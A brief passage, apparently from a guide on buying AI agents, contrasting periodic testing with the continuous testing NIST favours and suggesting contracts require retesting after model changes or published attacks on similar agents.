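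This is slow compared with the continuous testing and updating that NIST favours. A buyer who wants faster action can write it into the contract, for example by requiring a new test whenever the vendor changes the model or someone publishes a successful attack on a similar agent.
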